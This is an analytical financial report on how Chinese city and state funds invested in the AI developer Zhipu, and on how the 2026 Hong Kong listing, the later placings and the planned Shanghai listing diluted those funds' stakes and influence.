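Zhipu also won a public contract in Hangzhou worth RMB61.28 million, equal to about a fifth of its 2024 revenue and about 14% of what the two Hangzhou funds invested. The city might well have chosen Zhipu even if its funds had not invested, because Zhipu had more revenue from large models in 2024 than any other independent Chinese developer and already sold systems to the public sector, including one that helps cities monitor bus traffic. In Shanghai, the city-owned carmaker SAIC was also a Zhipu client, according to TechNode, and there is no sign that this was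 connected to the Pudong investment.

Local funds in China have long asked for reinvestment, which requires a company or fund manager to spend some multiple of the public money locally. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments not to set up funds to attract companies and encouraged them to lower or drop reinvestment requirements. Cities that still wanted something in return for their money then had a reason to leave it out of the contract.

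Prestige also mattered, at least afterwards. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents Zhipu's listing as proof that the city is at the forefront of large-model development worldwide. The funds could also hope for an ordinary profit. Those that bought in B6 paid about 43% less per share than the public did in January 2026, though they could not have known the listing price when they invested.

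### Why the money came when it did

State funds began investing in Zhipu before the event most often used to explain their interest, the rise of DeepSeek. That Hangzhou company's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, persuaded many people that Chinese developers could compete with American ones at low cost. The Beijing and Tianjin funds had already paid RMB1.95 billion in rounds that closed in 2024, as much as all the city funds paid in 2025. Preparations had started even earlier if the Tianjin subsidiary of October 2024 was part of the Haihe deal.

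DeepSeek may still have led state funds to invest more or decide faster in 2025. Zhuhai signed its first loan agreement six days after DeepSeek released R1. That is very little time for a city-owned fund to examine a company and agree terms, so the talks had probably begun before the release. Its second loan, seven weeks later, was four times as large. By then, city governments across China could see that R1 had succeeded and that other cities were interested in Zhipu.

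The US added Zhipu to its Entity List four days before R1 was released, so the timing raises the same problem. The Commerce Department said that Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The listing restricted sales of American technology to Zhipu but did not forbid investment in it. Lenovo, which sells computers worldwide, signed its loan agreement with Zhipu three weeks later. The listing may even have made Zhipu more attractive to Chinese cities, as a national company under foreign pressure, but there is no direct evidence that any fund invested for that reason.

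The order of events better fits the explanation that private money became scarcer. The seven technology investors that paid RMB1.1 billion in 2023 paid RMB430 million in B5 and nothing in B6, while state investment grew. These investors seem to have lost interest in Zhipu at its new price, more than private money was short in general, because Alibaba could still lead Moonshot AI's big round in early 2024. Zhipu's pre-money valuation had more than tripled between B4 and B6, and technology companies that already owned shares had less reason to buy more. The list of buyers also doesn't show whom Zhipu turned away, and the company may have preferred investors that could bring public contracts and computing projects.

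Cities may have competed to invest in Zhipu in both years. Haidian, Daxing and Wuqing, all in or near Beijing, invested in the same month. In 2025 Zhipu secured three rounds of state-backed funding within weeks, as The Manila Times noted. Beijing's AI fund put in a second RMB200 million after other cities had begun to court the Beijing company. However, the investments would also have clustered this way if Zhipu had opened a round to several governments at once and given them all the same deadline.

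Investors that wanted shares at the private price had to buy before Zhipu applied to list. Preparations for the listing were under way by the end of January 2025, the date of the accounts used for the change of legal form. *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (Chang and Li, 2025) reports that Zhipu signed an agreement with the investment bank CICC on 31 March to prepare for the listing. The last state money arrived on or before 29 May, and Zhipu applied a month later. The approaching listing explains the rush of investment in spring 2025 better than DeepSeek or the Entity List does. It explains less about December 2024, and very little about the Beijing AI fund's first purchase, which belonged to a part of B5 that was already in the news in May 2024.

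## How far Zhipu depended on state money, before and after its listing

State-majority funds supplied half of the money Zhipu raised privately. In late 2025 they held less than a fifth of its shares and had little formal power over its board. Figures up to the listing come from the prospectus unless another source is cited.

### Half the money, less than a fifth of the shares

| Group | Paid to Zhipu (RMB million) | Share of B6 | Share of all private capital | Stake before the listing |
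|---|---|---|---|---|
| All state-majority funds (11) | 4,179 | 86% | 50% | 18.4% |
| Local state funds only (8) | 2,950 | 63% | 35% | 12.4% |
| Seven technology investors | 1,530 | none | 18% | 14.2% |
| Founders and employee partnerships | – | – | – | 33.0% |

Local state funds paid RMB2.75 billion in the B6 round, 63% of its RMB4.377 billion total, and Beijing's AI fund had paid RMB200 million in the earlier B5 round. The wider count of state money also includes Tianjin's Haihe fund (RMB950 million), the social security vehicle (RMB229 million) and the fund backed by Xiamen (RMB50 million).

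The 50% share would fall to 47% without the two funds that Legend Capital manages, or rise to 52% if the two probable state investors from Shenzhen and Hubei were included.

State funds got fewer shares for their money because they invested late. By the end of the B4 round, state-majority funds had supplied RMB95 million of the RMB2.63 billion Zhipu had raised, or less than 4%. They then bought most of their shares at the B6 price. On average they paid Zhipu about RMB57 a share, while all other investors in the eight rounds paid about RMB25. Zhuhai invested RMB500 million and got less than half as many shares as Meituan got for RMB300 million.

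### Could Zhipu have managed without it?

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had revenue of RMB191 million and a net loss of RMB2.36 billion. The loss included non-cash charges, and the company used about RMB1.96 billion in cash.

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports a full-year loss of RMB4.72 billion on revenue of RMB724 million. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out charges of this kind, was RMB3.18 billion, almost exactly what the company spent on research and development. Even without those charges, revenue covered less than a fifth of its costs.

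By June 2025, state-majority funds had paid Zhipu RMB4.18 billion, and the company held RMB2.55 billion in cash. Without the funds' money, and with everything else unchanged, it would have been about RMB1.6 billion short. The funds put RMB3.75 billion into the B6 round, enough for eleven and a half months at the rate Zhipu was spending. The round's other investors put in RMB627 million, enough for less than two months. Zhipu listed about thirteen months after it received the first of the state-majority funds' B6 money.

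Zhipu could probably have survived without the state funds, but as a smaller company with a lower valuation and slower research. Its research spending nearly doubled between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and it would have spent less if it had had less money. It could also have sold shares at a lower price, though the discounted share sales of August 2025 raised only about RMB386 million.

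These totals may understate the state's support because they leave out government grants, subsidised computing power and sales to public bodies. Zhipu's 2025 results break down revenue by product and method of deployment, but not by type of customer. Installing models on customers' own machines, which suits government offices and state companies with sensitive data, brought in 74% of revenue. But sales to the state cannot have brought in as much money as its investment did. Zhipu's total revenue from 2022 to 2025 was RMB1.22 billion, less than a third of what state-majority funds invested, and many of its customers were private.

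### Votes and influence

The founders and the partnerships that hold employees' shares have agreed to vote together. Their combined 33% stake was nearly twice that of all the state-majority funds together. Liu Debing, the chairman, controlled about 25% because he is the general partner of the founders' partnership and of both employee partnerships. The employees receive the profits on their shares but have no vote.

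Because of the agreement, the list of disclosed holdings on the financial site etnet shows several founders each with the same 123 million shares, or 54.80%. This is the number of unlisted shares the group holds jointly, and 54.80% is their share of that class only, so the founders did not own a majority of Zhipu.

In December 2025 Knowledge Atlas Technology named nine directors and proposed directors. Four were founders or executives, and three were independent. Legend Capital had nominated another, Li Jiaqing, and the last, Wang Meng, was a non-executive director. Even if Wang represented a state fund, the state would have one vote in nine. The investors' rights to nominate directors lapsed at the listing.

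Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting to approve major changes such as a merger, so a group with more than a third of the votes cast can block them. The founders can do this at most meetings because many small shareholders do not vote. The eleven state-majority funds could do it only if they all voted together and more than half of the other votes were not cast. These funds answer to different cities and districts, and Zhipu described its investors as independent of one another.

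Small stakes can bring influence in China. In 2021 state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. Before Zhipu's listing, its investors approved its annual budgets. A city that owns shares may also be a customer, or may control land and computing centres that the company wants to use, so Zhipu's managers would have reason to listen to it even if it had few votes.

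Much of the state's power over Zhipu comes from regulation and would exist even if every investor were private. A Chinese company must file with the national securities regulator before it lists abroad and complete another filing before it offers a chatbot to the public.

In June 2025 OpenAI drew attention to Zhipu's state backing. The prospectus supports that description, since state-majority funds had by then supplied about $580 million, roughly half of the $1.2 billion or so that investors had paid. Any higher figure for Chinese state investment must include private money or money that cities had announced but not paid. Almost all of the state money had arrived in the previous year, and it did not make Zhipu state-owned.

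### The Hong Kong listing

Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It sold 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion at a valuation of about HK$51 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) puts the valuation at HK$51.8 billion. The two figures differ because of the over-allotment option, which let the underwriters sell up to 15% more shares. Caixin's figure is consistent with Zhipu issuing all of those extra shares.

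Zhipu issued all the shares covered by the option. Its share price and market value in June 2026 imply a total of 445.8 million shares, exactly the number it would have after doing so. The listing therefore raised about HK$5 billion in all.

Most of the shares went to cornerstone investors, who commit before an offering to buy a fixed amount and usually to hold it for six months. Zhipu expected only 11.7 million shares to be free to trade on the first day, which means cornerstone investors took the other 25.7 million in the main offering, worth HK$2.98 billion. Some of these investors may have been state-linked, but even if all of them were, state investors would have held about 22% of Zhipu after the listing, less than the founders' 30%.

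Zhipu expected to keep HK$4.17 billion from its listing after costs, not counting the extra shares, and planned to spend 70% of it on research into general AI models, according to the broker uSMART.

### Nearly $10 billion in nine months

Zhipu's share price rose more than seventeenfold in its first five months. After it released a new model, GLM-5.2, the shares closed at HK$2,094 on 18 June, which valued the company at more than HK$930 billion (财新网, *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元*, 2026).

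Hong Kong generally bars a newly listed company from issuing more shares for six months. Almost as soon as that period ended, Zhipu launched a placing, a sale of new shares to selected investors. On 9 July, Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu was seeking HK$31.4 billion. It completed the sale four days later, issuing 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each to at least six buyers, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). The sale raised about $4 billion, more than three times as much as all of Zhipu's private rounds combined.

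By 11 September the shares had fallen to HK$793, half of what the July buyers had paid, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026). The next day Zhipu agreed to sell more shares at HK$714, a 10% discount. On 14 September the shares fell by as much as another 10.5%, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026).

Zhipu completed both parts of the September fundraising within a week, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). It sold 21.965 million shares for HK$15.68 billion (about $2 billion) and issued convertible bonds for $3.02 billion. The bonds pay no interest, and Zhipu must repay them in 2027 if the share price stays too low to make conversion worthwhile.

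Zhipu raised about $9.7 billion from the listing, the two placings and the bonds, which reduced state-majority funds' share of its total fundraising from half to about 5%. The true share may be higher, because Zhipu described the buyers in the placings only as independent, and they could have included state investors.

Each issue of new shares also reduced the state's percentage stake:

| | Total shares (million) | State-majority funds | Local state funds only | Founders' group |
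|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | 402.8 | 18.4% | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| After the listing | 445.8 | 16.6% | 11.2% | 29.8% |
| After the July placing | 465.6 | 15.9% | 10.8% | 28.6% |
| After the September placing | 487.6 | 15.2% | 10.3% | 27.3% |
| If the bonds convert at HK$714 and Shanghai issues the maximum | about 559 | 13.3% | 9.0% | 23.8% |

The table assumes that none of these holders bought more shares. The last row is a rough upper estimate of the dilution, because a conversion price above HK$714 would mean fewer new shares.

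State shareholders had no separate veto over the July sale. Zhipu sold the shares under a general mandate, according to the title of its announcement, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*. Shareholders grant such a mandate in advance, and the board then decides when to sell and to whom.

The July placing alone raised about eight times Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025, but Zhipu expects to spend much more than it did that year. In its annual results, it said that demand had exceeded its supply of computing power since February 2026 and that it would keep increasing its investment. If the bondholders want cash in 2027, repaying them would also take most of the July proceeds.

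### The planned Shanghai listing

On 1 June 2026 Zhipu announced a plan to raise RMB15 billion on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. In *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*, Lee calls the company "capital-hungry" and notes that the target was more than double what it had raised in Hong Kong. According to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), RMB12 billion would go to general-purpose models, RMB2 billion to Zhipu's online platform for using them, and RMB1 billion to working capital.

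Before listing in mainland China, a company must be tutored by a securities firm. On 17 June, Zhipu's tutoring reached the acceptance stage, in which the regulator checks the results. After that stage, the company still has to apply to the exchange and register the share issue with the national regulator.

Zhipu planned to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million shares, according to 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：智谱冲刺科创板引关注* (2026). That was 2% to 8% of the enlarged company at the time. At the 11 September share price, Zhipu would need to issue about 22 million shares to raise RMB15 billion, which would lower the state-majority funds' stake from 15.2% to 14.6%. The state's total stake might not fall, because Shanghai listings often reserve shares for strategic investors, who can include state funds.

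The mainland listing could matter more to the state funds as a way to sell their shares. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, the large technology investors converted all their shares into H shares, the kind that trade there, but the eight local state funds converted only about 40% of theirs. A mainland listing would normally make the rest tradable in Shanghai.

### Lock-ups and paper gains

Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for 12 months, so investors from the private rounds could not sell until January 2027. Yet 每日经济新闻 reported on 7 July 2026 that Zhipu's first locked-up shares were being released that day.

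Both can be true because different rules cover different shareholders. Hong Kong's rules for specialist technology companies locked up Legend's and Meituan's shares for only six months, but the Chinese ban still applied to them after that period ended in July. The ban did not cover cornerstone investors because they had bought new shares in the listing, so the shares released in July were almost certainly theirs.

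The early investors cannot sell their shares until January 2027, so their profits are unrealized. At HK$793 a share, Prosperity7's 4.95 million shares were worth about $500 million, nearly 17 times the $30 million it had paid. All of them are H shares, so Prosperity7 can sell them in Hong Kong once the ban ends.

Zhuhai's fund held 8.26 million shares, worth about RMB5.6 billion at the same price, or 11 times its investment of RMB500 million. The 30% that are H shares were worth about RMB1.7 billion, so the fund could recover three times its investment without selling anything in Shanghai.

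Large sales would probably fetch less than the market price. In September Zhipu had to offer a 10% discount to sell shares equal to 4.5% of the company. The state-majority funds held more than three times that many shares, and they become free to sell on the same day as the founders, Meituan, Ant and every other early investor.
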